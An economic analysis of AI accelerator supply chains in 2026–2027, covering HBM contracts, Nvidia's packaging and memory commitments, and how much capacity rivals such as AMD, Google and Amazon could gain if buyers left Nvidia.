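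Samsung's claim was narrower. It said on 29 October that it had sold all its HBM for 2027 at its target prices and that customers kept asking for more, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026). It expected memory to remain in short supply in 2028 but did not say it had sold that year's output.

Micron was the most cautious. On 30 September it said it had agreements for most of its 2027 HBM and commitments for more than 75% of its total 2027 output, according to *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026).

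| Maker | HBM | Total output | Long-term agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 2027 volume and price agreed | Over 50% of 2027 and 2028 capacity under contract | 14 customers |
| Samsung | 2027 sold out | Target of 60–70% of capacity under contract by 2030 | 10 customers, 10 more in talks |
| Micron | Most of 2027 under agreement | Over 75% of 2027 committed | 26 agreements |

In August, TweakTown's *Memory capacity for all of 2027 has reportedly been booked and sold* (2026) relayed a DIGITIMES story, based on unnamed industry insiders, that the three companies had already sold all their DRAM and HBM for 2027. Micron's later figures contradict this, since up to a quarter of its 2027 output still had no committed buyer at the end of September. The report was close to the truth for HBM, at least by October, but it overstated sales of ordinary DRAM, unless "sold" includes volumes that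 makers had set aside for customers who had not yet signed.

A maker's claim to be sold out also deserves some caution, because it helps the maker raise prices and reassure shareholders. The contracts are better evidence. Micron's agreements, some of which run to 2031, represent about $150 billion in future sales. They are "take-or-pay", meaning the customer owes the money even if it does not take the memory, and customers have backed them with $32 billion in financial commitments, mostly cash deposits. SK Hynix's agreements typically last five years, with deposits and a price that can move within an agreed range. Samsung extends its agreements by a year every year.

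The companies have not named most of these customers. SK Hynix says its 14 include leading cloud providers. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have reportedly sought long-term supplies of server memory from SK Hynix and Samsung, in some cases until 2035, but it is unclear whether any has signed. The makers' published totals also combine HBM with other memory and leave out the price each customer paid. Based on the public figures, Google and Amazon could have used such contracts to secure years of HBM for their own chips, or to buy mainly ordinary memory for their servers.

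### How HBM is divided among chip designers

The best available breakdown is for 2025. Epoch AI estimates each designer's spending on HBM as follows:

HBM spending = chips made × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

For example, 100,000 accelerators with 288 gigabytes each, at an illustrative price of $15 per gigabyte and a packaging yield of 97%, would account for about $445 million of HBM. Epoch AI then divides each designer's spending by the size of the world market, which was about $35 billion in 2025. TrendForce's estimates are similar:

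| Designer | Epoch AI, 2025 | TrendForce, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 69% | 68% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| AMD | 7% | 10% |
| Amazon | 6% | 8% |

Epoch AI and TrendForce nearly agree on Nvidia's share but differ more on its rivals' shares. AMD's share is worth about $2.5 billion in Epoch AI's estimate and $3.5 billion in TrendForce's. As with packaging, Epoch AI's figures for Google and Amazon are probably too low. The shares measure spending, so a designer that buys newer, more expensive memory will have a smaller share of the gigabytes than of the spending.

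The companies also buy HBM in different ways. An estimate of Broadcom's HBM purchases can include memory for both Google's and Meta's chips. Amazon buys HBM directly to reduce its costs, according to Patel and colleagues. A direct contract might also give Amazon more control over where the memory goes if one of its design partners changes.

Nvidia's share rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025 and passed 75% by the end of that year, partly because its newer chips carry far more memory and partly because US export controls closed the Chinese market at the end of 2024. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China in December 2024 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Much of that was probably older HBM2E, which Nvidia's newest chips could not have used. Still, within a year after Chinese customers had to stop buying, the four American designers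 were taking almost all the supply, and Nvidia had gained the most.

A reasonable guess is that Nvidia takes between 60% and 75% of HBM by value in 2026. It began the year near the top of that range, and its rivals have been expanding. Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to remain by far the largest buyer in 2027, followed by Broadcom.

Nvidia buys so much HBM that a small change in its purchases would matter a great deal to its rivals. If total production had stayed the same in 2025, but Nvidia had bought a tenth less and Google, AMD and Amazon had received the difference, their combined supply would have risen by a third on Epoch AI's figures, or by a quarter on TrendForce's.

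### Can ordinary DRAM lines make HBM?

Memory makers can convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM because both products start with similar wafers. A converted line needs extra tools to etch and fill the vias, thin the wafers and add bumps to both sides. The maker also needs more equipment for stacking and testing. Patel and colleagues identify the via tools as the main bottleneck, and the industry now measures HBM capacity by how many wafers those tools can process.

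How quickly a maker can change its HBM output depends on the equipment it already has. Samsung's HBM4 went from its first volume shipments in February to about 60% of HBM revenue by the third quarter, so a company with HBM equipment in place can make the change within months. A line without that equipment probably needs about a year. According to Seok, HBM suppliers negotiate prices a year ahead because they need time to prepare stacking and packaging capacity. Micron had agreed the price and volume of all its 2026 HBM by December 2025 (MarketBeat, 2025). The wait for new capacity may be getting longer, because Samsung has complained of slower equipment deliveries (이, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 실적 올해 넘는다"…HBM 완판에 2028년까지 공급난 전망*).

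However, the makers may not want to convert more lines. If HBM needs three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, it must sell for more than three times the price to bring in more revenue per wafer. Suppose HBM sells for $15 per gigabyte and ordinary DRAM for $3. HBM then earns five times as much per gigabyte, so converting would raise the maker's revenue. If ordinary DRAM rises to $9, HBM earns only 1.7 times as much, and converting would reduce revenue.

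In early 2026, ordinary DRAM prices rose rapidly and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) prices fell behind, because makers renegotiate ordinary DRAM prices every quarter but HBM prices only once a year. By April, Samsung was earning better margins on ordinary DRAM than on HBM.

The new contracts for 2027 should restore some of the incentive to make HBM. Micron said that its HBM prices for 2027 had risen sharply, which narrowed the gap in margins between HBM and ordinary DRAM, and SK Hynix also expected the gap to narrow. But ordinary DRAM may still be more profitable, and its price has kept rising, with SK Hynix's average DRAM price up more than 25% in the third quarter. Converting production to HBM raises that price further, because each extra gigabyte of HBM removes about three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM from the market.

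A large buyer could offset this by paying more or by funding the equipment. Epoch AI noted reports that major customers had offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. Google and Amazon could afford such an offer, but so could Nvidia. Factory space also takes time to build, and most of the extra space Micron is now funding will open in late 2028 or later, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026). In the meantime, existing contracts for ordinary DRAM limit how many lines the makers can convert.

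Shorter stacks are a quicker way to supply more accelerators. The 12,000 DRAM dies in 1,000 12-high stacks could make 1,500 8-high stacks instead, given enough base dies. Some customers are considering this change, and SK Hynix said they want to build more accelerators from a limited supply of memory (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Each shorter stack holds less memory, although the larger-capacity dies in HBM4E would make up much of the difference. Nvidia is reportedly one of these customers, so many of the extra stacks could end up in its chips.

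## If buyers left Nvidia, would its capacity pass to rivals?

Nvidia shares its packaging and memory suppliers with AMD and Google, so any capacity it stops using would be available to them. A rival with separate factories would have to build more to serve the departing buyers, whereas AMD would only need the capacity Nvidia had reserved. If that is right, shared supply makes it easier for buyers to leave Nvidia.

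The best objection to the claim that buyers are stuck is that Nvidia's capacity would pass to rivals if they left. Capacity has moved between chipmakers before, when Nvidia took over packaging slots that AMD and Broadcom had given up. But Nvidia could keep its capacity by backfilling, which means selling cancelled chips to customers who are already waiting. Even if it runs out of customers, long-term contracts may let it keep the capacity.

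### How many buyers could leave before Nvidia sold fewer chips?

In August 2026 Nvidia published its first forecast for a whole year ahead. It expected revenue to grow by about 70% in its fiscal year 2028, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028. But its customers' forecasts pointed to demand doubling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026). Gerut's *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (2026) is less clear, with "growth doubling" in one place and demand growing at 100% in another, but a doubling of demand is the more natural reading.

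Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said supply explained the gap between the two figures. Colette Kress, the finance chief, expected supply to "remain a bottleneck" until at least the end of that fiscal year, as CFO Dive reported.

These two numbers are enough for a simple model. If Nvidia's sales in fiscal 2027 are set at 1, demand for the next year is D = 2.0 and supply is S = 1.7, so 15% of demand will go unmet. If buyers who account for 10% of demand leave because of governance features, Nvidia still has demand for 1.8 but can make only 1.7, so it sells every chip and gives up no capacity at TSMC. Its sales fall below 1.7 only if more than 15% of demand leaves.

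If x is the share of demand that leaves, the fraction of Nvidia's capacity that it no longer needs is:

r = max(0, 1 − (1 − x) × D/S)

The term (1 − x) × D is the demand that remains. Dividing it by S gives the fraction of its supply that Nvidia still uses, and Nvidia releases the rest. The "max" keeps the released share from falling below zero.

How much this helps rivals depends on Nvidia's share of all packaging, s, and on the part of the released capacity that rivals can convert to their own chips, c:

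growth in rivals' packaging = s × r × c ÷ (1 − s)

Suppose 30% of demand leaves and Nvidia has 45% of the packaging. Remaining demand is 0.7 × 2.0 = 1.4, which needs about 82% of Nvidia's supply, so r is about 18%. Of every 100 wafers of packaging, Nvidia had 45 and releases about 8. If rivals can use all 8, they go from 55 wafers to 63, a gain of about 14%. If they can use only half, the gain is about 7%.

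Most estimates put Nvidia's share of TSMC's own lines in 2027 above 45%. With a 55% share, Nvidia would have more capacity to release and its rivals would start with less, so the rivals would gain 22% if they could use all the released capacity and 11% if they could use half.

Even with perfect conversion, rivals could serve only half of the departing demand in this example. That demand equals 0.6 times Nvidia's fiscal 2027 sales. Customers on the waiting list take the capacity for 0.3, and rivals get the capacity for the other 0.3.

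AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises bought 44% of Nvidia's data centre products in the quarter to October 2026, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The foreign neoclouds that have to use Fleet Intelligence are only part of that group. If the group makes up a similar share of next year's demand, a third of it would have to leave before Nvidia sold fewer chips, and two-thirds to reach the 30% in the example. A boycott by foreign neoclouds alone might therefore release no capacity.

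Some of those neoclouds could still get rival chips, because some customers who take the cancelled Nvidia chips may otherwise have waited for AMD's. If a neocloud that dislikes tracking trades places with one that doesn't mind it, both get the chips they want without AMD making any more. How many neoclouds could switch this way depends on how many chips AMD has not yet promised to anyone.

### How solid is the waiting list?

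During a shortage, customers have good reason to order more than they need. A cloud company that expects to receive half of its order may ask for twice as much, or order from both Nvidia and AMD and keep whichever chips arrive first. Nvidia's customers don't seem to pay much in advance. At the end of July 2026, Nvidia held $2.8 billion of customer advances, about 3% of one quarter's revenue, according to NVIDIA's (2026) quarterly filing with US regulators. Nvidia may have reason to doubt the total of its customers' forecasts, as C.C. Wei of TSMC doubts the total of his customers' forecasts.

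Double ordering would weaken the case for backfilling, because a customer who has ordered twice will not take a third chip when someone else cancels. If a tenth of the August demand was duplicate orders, real demand was 1.8, and Nvidia could lose less than 6% of it before selling fewer chips. If 15% was duplicate orders, there was no waiting list, and every customer who left would free up capacity.

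| Assumption | Demand that can leave before Nvidia sells less | Capacity released if 30% leaves | Rivals' gain if they can use all of it | Rivals' gain if they can use half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 2.0, supply 1.7 (August) | 15% | 18% | 14% | 7% |
| Demand 2.0, supply 1.75 | 12.5% | 20% | 16% | 8% |
| A tenth of August demand is duplicate orders | 6% | 26% | 21% | 11% |
| 15% of August demand is duplicate orders | 0% | 30% | 25% | 12% |
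| Demand 2.5, supply 1.7 | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second row uses Nvidia's November forecast, which raised expected growth from 70% to 75%. That would shrink the waiting list if demand had stayed the same, but Nvidia's reasons for the increase included stronger demand as well as extra manufacturing capacity. If demand rose from 2.0 to about 2.06, the share that could leave without effect would still be 15%. The last row covers the possibility that demand was higher than 2.0, since Huang said that without supply limits growth would be "a lot, a lot higher".

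There is some evidence that the demand is real. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), executives told investors that customers were fully using Nvidia's chips in every cloud it serves, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. Chiam, Xie and Wang offer more independent evidence in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (2026). In March 2026, they and their colleagues at SemiAnalysis asked every neocloud they knew for a small cluster of GPUs and found that other customers had taken everything. Rental prices were rising even for Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old, and duplicate orders for new chips would not explain that increase. These findings are weak evidence of how many chips customers will want in late 2027, however.

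A customer also needs a building, power and money before it can take chips from a cancelled order. The departing buyer will want its own data centre for the rival chips it hopes to get, so the replacement customer needs a separate site. In its July accounts, Nvidia acknowledged that AI clouds and model developers wanted more computing power than they could finance. A waiting list full of such firms overstates how many chips they could actually buy.

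Nvidia has tried to fix this with its own balance sheet. It has agreed to rent computing capacity that some neoclouds fail to sell to others, a commitment worth $36 billion at the end of July. It has also signed preliminary agreements with large investors who aim to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Kress described Nvidia's platform as "fungible and durable", meaning that another customer could use the equipment if a partner changed its plans. These arrangements make backfilling more likely because Nvidia can help a poorly funded customer replace a departing one.

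The model also leaves out prices. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028 and plans to raise its prices that year. If its waiting list ran out, it could drop the increase or offer discounts long before it gave up a packaging slot. When an analyst asked in November whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its share against custom chips, Kress avoided a direct answer. Because Nvidia's margins leave it room to cut prices, the model probably overstates how much capacity Nvidia would release.

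### What Nvidia has already promised to buy

Nvidia's supply commitments are its contractual obligations to buy components or reserve manufacturing capacity. They rose from $4.9 billion in January 2023 to $95.2 billion in January 2026, according to Realtid's *Nvidias dolda miljardrisk* (2026). They then reached $119 billion in April, $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Realtid cautions that the July figure uses a somewhat wider definition than the January ones.

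The totals rose mainly because of memory. In August Kress said that higher memory prices had led Nvidia to reset its expectations. Part of the increase therefore reflects higher prices, and the supply Nvidia has secured has grown by less than the dollar figures suggest.

| Nvidia's fiscal year | Due as of July 2026 | Due as of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $92 billion | $69 billion |
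| 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $12 billion | $26 billion |
| Total | $279 billion | $390 billion |

Nvidia's supply commitments for fiscal 2028 more than doubled in three months, to $203 billion. Its revenue for fiscal 2027, including its forecast for the last quarter, comes to about $424 billion. Growth of 75% would raise that to roughly $741 billion in fiscal 2028, and at the expected margin those goods would cost $200 billion to $208 billion to make. The commitments fall within that range, which suggests that Nvidia has already arranged most of the supply needed to meet its forecast, although some of the money may pay for parts it will use later. If 30% of demand left and Nvidia needed a fifth less supply, it would not need about $40 billion of that year's commitments.

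Nvidia has also paid suppliers to build capacity for it. It announced a group of these deals in October and added more in November. Amkor Technology said its agreements with Nvidia total $3 billion, including a new $1.3 billion agreement for South Korea.

| Supplier | Service | Nvidia's contribution | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amkor | Packaging in Arizona and South Korea | About $3 billion of agreements, including prepayments | Korean interposer capacity to grow by over 300% by the end of 2028 |
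| SPIL | Interposers, packaging and testing in Taiwan | "Multibillion-dollar funding" | By mid-2029 |
| Kinsus | Substrates | Multi-year agreement, amount not given | Production from the second half of 2027, extra capacity by the third quarter of 2028 |
| Ibiden | Substrates | Multibillion-dollar advance | From early 2028 |
| Unimicron | Substrates | Capacity reservation, amount not given | From the second quarter of 2027, complete by mid-2028 |
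| KYEC | Testing in the United States | $1.1 billion advance | April 2027 |

NVIDIA describes the new capacity at SPIL and Kinsus as "dedicated to NVIDIA". Most of the lines in the table will open in mid-2027 or later, so they will hardly affect what a rival can get in the next few months. They matter more in 2028 and 2029, when much of the industry's new packaging and substrate capacity may already be reserved. But suppliers might not have built some of these lines without Nvidia's money, and in that case Nvidia's reservation takes no capacity away from AMD.

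### Could Nvidia cancel, resell or leave capacity idle?

According to Nvidia's July accounts, some agreements let it cancel, reschedule or adjust its purchases before it places firm orders, possibly at extra cost. But in its list of risks, Nvidia warns that it "may be unable to reduce these commitments" if demand is weaker than expected. Both can be true because Nvidia has many suppliers, and it doesn't disclose how much of the $390 billion is flexible.

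In a shortage, though, a supplier often has reason to release a customer from its contract. Suppose Nvidia has a take-or-pay contract with SK Hynix and no longer wants the memory. SK Hynix loses nothing by releasing Nvidia and selling to AMD at the same price, and it gains if AMD will pay more.

John Belton, a fund manager whom Gerut quotes, thinks Nvidia signed early to lock in prices, so its contract price may well be below the market price. Nvidia would then want to use the memory, or resell it if the contract allows. Either way, someone can make money by moving the memory to a company that has customers for it. A contract may delay this while the parties negotiate, but it gives them no reason to waste the memory.

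Contracts are more likely to leave capacity idle when no other buyer wants it, and in that case rivals would not be short of capacity. The main exception is a line that the supplier built for one customer and has promised not to use for others. NVIDIA has not said whether SPIL or Kinsus could sell AMD unused time on the lines dedicated to NVIDIA.

Rivals cannot reuse the parts already built into Nvidia chips, even if contracts change. Google, for example, cannot use a logic die made to Nvidia's design or memory already attached to that die. At the end of July, Nvidia had $31.6 billion of inventory, equal to about four months of sales at cost. A buyer who left today would free little of that stock for rivals.

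### How TSMC chooses between customers

If Nvidia gave up packaging slots, TSMC would decide who got them. Chiam and colleagues call it the "kingmaker" among customers competing for its 3-nanometre wafers. They write that in 2026 TSMC gave AI companies clear priority over phone and PC makers. AI chips are larger and need more complex packaging, so each one brings TSMC more money. AI chips have also produced most of TSMC's growth, and the large AI developers plan several years ahead.

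All these reasons apply to Google's and AMD's accelerators as well as Nvidia's, which suggests that capacity released by Nvidia would go to another AI chip designer before a phone maker. They don't show which designer would get the capacity, or whether TSMC would hold it for Nvidia for a while in the hope that its customers returned. TSMC would probably prefer not to depend too heavily on one customer, which should help the rivals, but this is a guess about its motives.

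Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 to accelerators would be enough for about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's seventh-generation TPUs. These figures cover logic dies only. A cancelled Nvidia order is more useful to a rival than a cancelled phone order, because it can free wafers, packaging and memory together.

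The phone estimate also shows that Nvidia, like its rivals, is waiting for spare capacity. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to be unable to meet demand for about two years from March 2026, so a company that wanted more wafers would need another to give some up. While the shortage lasts and Nvidia still has unserved customers, it will compete for any capacity that others release and has little reason to offer its own.

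### Would Nvidia shut out its rivals on purpose?

Economists call it foreclosure when a company denies its rivals something they need, such as a component or access to customers. To foreclose rivals from packaging, Nvidia would need enough control over the supply to hurt them and a reason to bear the cost. It could, for example, keep paying for packaging lines it did not use so that AMD could not have them.

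Nvidia has some of that control. It takes at least about half of TSMC's CoWoS wafers and most of the world's HBM, and it has paid for dedicated lines elsewhere. But it doesn't own TSMC's packaging lines or the memory factories. TSMC would lose business if it let one customer block others' growth, so that customer would have to compensate it for the loss.

Nvidia has even less incentive to leave capacity idle to keep it from AMD. The parts and manufacturing for an Nvidia product that sells for $100 cost roughly $27, so Nvidia would lose up to $27 by leaving that supply unused. If it made the product and sold it to another buyer at half price, it would take in $50, and AMD would be just as short of packaging. Leaving capacity idle only makes sense if Nvidia can't find a buyer even at a steep discount, or if it fears having to give all its other customers discounts too. That fear is reasonable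 for a company with such high margins, so it's plausible, though unlikely, that Nvidia would deliberately leave capacity idle.

Nvidia disclosed in its July accounts that regulators in the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, China and South Korea had sent it broad requests for information. The requests cover, among other things, how Nvidia allocates supply and its agreements with suppliers and customers. They are not accusations, but Nvidia would take a legal risk if it hoarded capacity under that kind of scrutiny.

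The clearest exclusive arrangement in the accounts covers a data centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for the campus. In return, the campus will host only Nvidia's equipment, with limited exceptions, under 20-year leases. OpenAI could still use AMD's chips elsewhere, but it could not replace most of the Nvidia chips on that campus with them.

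If Nvidia books most of the packaging capacity, AMD is left with equally little whether Nvidia needs the capacity to fill orders or wants to keep it from rivals. A buyer who wants to leave therefore has little reason to care about Nvidia's motive. The motive does matter to a regulator, who could stop hoarding but would find it much harder to object to Nvidia filling its orders.

### What happened when Nvidia lost sales in China

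In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia suddenly lost customers for chips it had already made or ordered, and took a charge of $4.5 billion for excess inventory and purchase obligations. Its total supply commitments were then just under $30 billion, about a thirteenth of what they are now.

Nvidia found little use for the H20s elsewhere. It sold about $650 million of them to a customer outside China in the following quarter. Large Chinese orders then did not come, and H20 sales fell to about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. The packaging and memory in the unsold chips helped neither Nvidia nor its rivals.

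Nvidia's total revenue grew by 6% between the quarter to April 2025 and the quarter to July 2025, despite the ban. Revenue from customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong fell from $9.7 billion to $4.0 billion, a drop equal to 13% of total revenue in the earlier quarter, but revenue from all other customers rose by $8.4 billion. These changes can be worked out from past figures in Nvidia's July 2026 accounts.

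This is close to what the backfilling model predicts when a company with a long waiting list loses an eighth of its sales. Nvidia replaced the lost revenue, but most of the new revenue came from Blackwell, which uses a different version of CoWoS from the H20. Nvidia may therefore not have reused the packaging slots it had planned for China.

The Chinese case also differs from a departure over governance features because US export controls restricted Nvidia's American rivals too, so the lost customers could not take their orders to AMD. Buyers who left over location checks would take their money elsewhere, and AMD could use it to bid for the released capacity. The Chinese case therefore probably understates how much capacity would pass to rivals.

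Nvidia later had a second, smaller setback with the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. The US government licensed limited sales to certain Chinese customers, but the Chinese government restricted the purchases. Nvidia shipped only a fraction of what the licences allowed and took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of fiscal 2027.

Nvidia had gone to Amkor to package these H200s, according to Chiam and colleagues. The failed sales therefore did little to free CoWoS slots at TSMC, where Nvidia's rivals were waiting. In July and October 2026, after its Chinese customers had gone, Nvidia signed the agreements that will expand Amkor's lines in Arizona and South Korea, so it still wanted more of Amkor's capacity.

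### How Nvidia used its packaging when HBM4 ran short

Nvidia can also keep its capacity by using it for a different chip. In March 2026 it reportedly raised production of Blackwell because it could not get enough HBM4 memory for Rubin, its newer chip. Blackwell uses the older HBM3E but needs the same kind of advanced packaging, so Nvidia could keep using its packaging capacity while HBM4 was short.

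In the same month, Chiam and colleagues wrote that Nvidia wanted HBM4 running at about 11 gigabits per second on each connection, and that memory makers were struggling to produce it with acceptable yields. The group expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin in 2026, but attributed this to Blackwell's more mature design and supply chain. The shortage did not hold Rubin back for long. The Rubin platform brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to October 2026, its first quarter of production shipments.

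When Nvidia was missing a component, it changed its mix of products and kept packaging slots that rivals might otherwise have taken over. This worked because customers still wanted Blackwell. Changing the mix would help less if buyers rejected every Nvidia accelerator because all the chips had the same governance features.

Even then, those features might not affect Nvidia's Vera server processors, which it sells separately from its GPUs and which also need advanced packaging. Kress expects Nvidia's processor revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028. If accelerator orders fell, Nvidia could move some of the packaging capacity to Vera, although this would not use up the HBM it had bought for its accelerators.

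## How long does it take to turn freed capacity into a rival's chip?

If Nvidia gives up a packaging slot on 1 January 2027, a rival can use the slot only if it already has finished logic dies and memory to put in the package. If the rival has to order new dies, its first extra accelerators will probably go through packaging in April or May, too late for the January slot, and ship in June or July.

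### From wafer to rack

Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a logic wafer about 10 weeks before the accelerator ships. Testing the wafer and cutting it into dies takes one to four weeks. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight more weeks.

Epoch AI's simpler estimate for 2025 uses a longer lag of 16 weeks for logic dies. The two figures probably measure from different points, since the 10 weeks run from the finished wafer, while 16 weeks before shipment the wafer may still be in the factory. Neither figure covers the whole time in the factory, which is three to four months for the most advanced chips, by a common rule of thumb. That estimate is the least certain number in the timeline.

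| Step | Weeks before the accelerator ships | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC starts the logic wafer | 23–27 | Assumes 13–17 weeks in the factory |
| TSMC finishes the logic wafer | 10 (range 8–14) | Epoch AI |
| Memory maker delivers the HBM | 8 (range 8–16) | Epoch AI |
| Packaging starts | 8 (range 6–10) | Epoch AI |

Amazon's Trainium3 chip fits this timeline. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that its wafers were entering production early in the year to support a large rise in output in the second half.

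The timeline assumes that TSMC can start the rival's wafers immediately. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were already full in 2026, so the rival needs some of Nvidia's wafer starts and packaging slots. If Nvidia gave up only packaging, the rival might have to wait much longer for dies.

Nvidia would also have reason to release capacity gradually. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of Nvidia's unfinished accelerators have already entered packaging at any given time, and more dies are still being made. Nvidia would want to finish and sell those chips, so it would probably cancel packaging slots several months away before next week's. That would delay the release but give rivals time to prepare dies.

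After the chip ships, someone has to build it into a server. AMD designed its newest accelerator, the MI455X, for a rack named Helios, which holds 72 GPUs, 18 server processors and 12 Ethernet switches, according to AMD. The switches come from Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 line, according to SemiAnalysis' *AMD Advancing AI*. Nvidia connects the GPUs in its racks with its own NVLink switches, so cancelling an Nvidia rack doesn't free up switches that AMD could use. Helios also uses a cabinet 1.2 metres wide and can draw more than 240 kilowatts, so a data centre laid out for ordinary racks may need changes. Two to six weeks seems a reasonable allowance for rack assembly once production is running smoothly, but a missing switch or cable could hold up 72 finished GPUs.

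### Which chips could use the capacity first

A company that already makes an accelerator in volume has the shortest wait. Google's seventh-generation TPU was in production in 2025, and Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350 series have also started shipping. These companies have already approved the memory, written the test programs and fixed the early faults. If they have spare dies and memory, they could ship extra chips about eight weeks after getting a packaging slot.

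It is hard to tell how many spare dies they have. At the end of March 2026, AMD held $4.7 billion of unfinished products, but that figure covers everything it sells. Epoch AI estimates that Instinct accelerators make up between 15% and 70% of AMD's inventory. The stock of spare dies is probably small, because a company that expects a packaging shortage has little reason to pay for dies it can't package.

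The MI455X is at an earlier stage. AMD began shipping complete racks in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *AMD (Q3 Results)*. Observer's *Lisa Su Is Giving AMD's Biggest A.I. Customers a Stake* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle were running work on the first systems, and that Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, had acknowledged that demand exceeded what AMD could supply. AMD planned to raise Helios production in the fourth quarter, according to 박's *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"* (2026).

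AMD would therefore welcome more packaging capacity, but it may not be able to use the capacity straight away. In the first months of production, a designer and its suppliers are still learning how to raise yields, shorten tests and assemble racks reliably. If AMD already plans to double its output over six months, it would have to grow even faster to use the capacity freed by Nvidia.

A chip that no one has designed yet can't use any of the freed capacity within a year. Even a variant of an existing family takes longer. Fudzilla (2025) described AMD's MI430X, a relative of the MI455X with the same amount of memory, on 20 November 2025, and AMD expects it to be available in 2027. AMD had already settled the chip's main specifications when that description was published, and availability was still at least 13 months away. A company starting its first custom accelerator would also need to design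 the chip, test early samples and get its memory approved.

### What AMD could use from a cancelled Rubin order

Nvidia's Rubin and AMD's MI455X compete for the same customers and arrived at about the same time, so they are a good test of how much capacity can move. Rubin's logic dies use TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* and ServeTheHome report that the MI455X has eight compute dies on the newer 2-nanometre process, plus two cache dies and two input-output dies on 3-nanometre lines. If Nvidia cancelled wafers, TSMC could use that capacity to make AMD's cache and input-output dies, but AMD would still have to find more 2-nanometre wafers for the compute dies.

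Those wafers suit Google and Amazon better, since their newest chips also use TSMC's 3-nanometre lines. By Chiam and colleagues' figures, the wafers for a million Rubins would supply dies for roughly two million seventh-generation TPUs, although each TPU does less computing than a Rubin. TSMC can switch only the wafers it has not started, because after that the chip's design is already in the silicon.

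AMD used CoWoS-S packaging for its earlier HBM accelerators and moved to CoWoS-L with the MI455X. Nvidia's newest GPUs also use CoWoS-L, so a packaging slot Nvidia releases is now the right type for AMD's newest chip. It may still be the wrong type for a TPU or Trainium chip that uses CoWoS-S.

The MI455X needs a second packaging process, which TSMC calls SoIC, to bond some of its dies on top of one another before they reach CoWoS. TrendForce relayed an estimate that TSMC's SoIC capacity would reach 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. That is far less than its CoWoS capacity, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the wafers carry different things. A CoWoS slot that Nvidia gives up doesn't come with any SoIC capacity.

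The number of rival chips that freed capacity can produce also depends on package size. The MI455X has 12 memory stacks and Rubin has eight. TSMC's 5.5-reticle packages, the largest it makes in volume, hold up to 12 stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*, so the MI455X is probably close to that size. Digital Citizen also reported that the MI455X uses more packaging capacity per accelerator than Rubin. Nine square interposers of 5.5 reticles fit on a wafer. If, for illustration, Rubin needed four reticles and the MI455X needed 5.5, a wafer would hold 12 Rubin interposers, and the packaging capacity for a million Rubins would be enough for 750,000 MI455Xs.

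Much of the equipment made for a particular chip can't be used for another. The wiring in an interposer or substrate matches one package, and so do the test program and the sockets that hold the chip during testing. The machines that make and test these parts are more flexible, but AMD would need its own designs, sockets and programs to use them. It already has these for the MI455X, though it may not have enough copies for a sudden increase in output.

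### How many AMD chips Rubin's memory could supply

According to NVIDIA, a Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM4. AMD lists 432 gigabytes for the MI455X. Both use stacks of 36 gigabytes, so the number of chips follows directly from the number of stacks:

1,000,000 Rubins × 8 stacks ÷ 12 stacks per MI455X ≈ 667,000 MI455Xs

This is the upper limit if both packages have the same yield. If AMD lost 5% of its packages and Nvidia lost none, AMD would get about 633,000 working chips. In the packaging example above, the same million Rubins would free enough slots for 750,000 MI455Xs, so AMD would run out of memory first.

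Counting chips makes the exchange look worse for AMD's customers than it is, because each MI455X can do more work than each NVIDIA chip. Chips are usually compared by peak computing speed in petaflops (PF), or million billion operations a second, with numbers stored in four bits (FP4) or eight bits (FP8). NVIDIA advertises 50 PF of FP4 for running models, but that figure assumes "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip some of the zeros. Its "dense" figure, without this shortcut, is 35 PF. That is the figure to compare with AMD's 40.3 PF, which ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* confirmed is also dense.

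| | One Rubin | One MI455X | 667,000 MI455Xs as a share of a million Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 capacity | 288 GB | 432 GB | 100% |
| Memory bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s | 81% |
| Dense FP4 | 35 PF | 40.3 PF | 77% |
| Dense FP8 | 17.5 PF | 20.1 PF | 77% |
| Dense FP4 per GB of memory | 0.122 PF | 0.093 PF | – |

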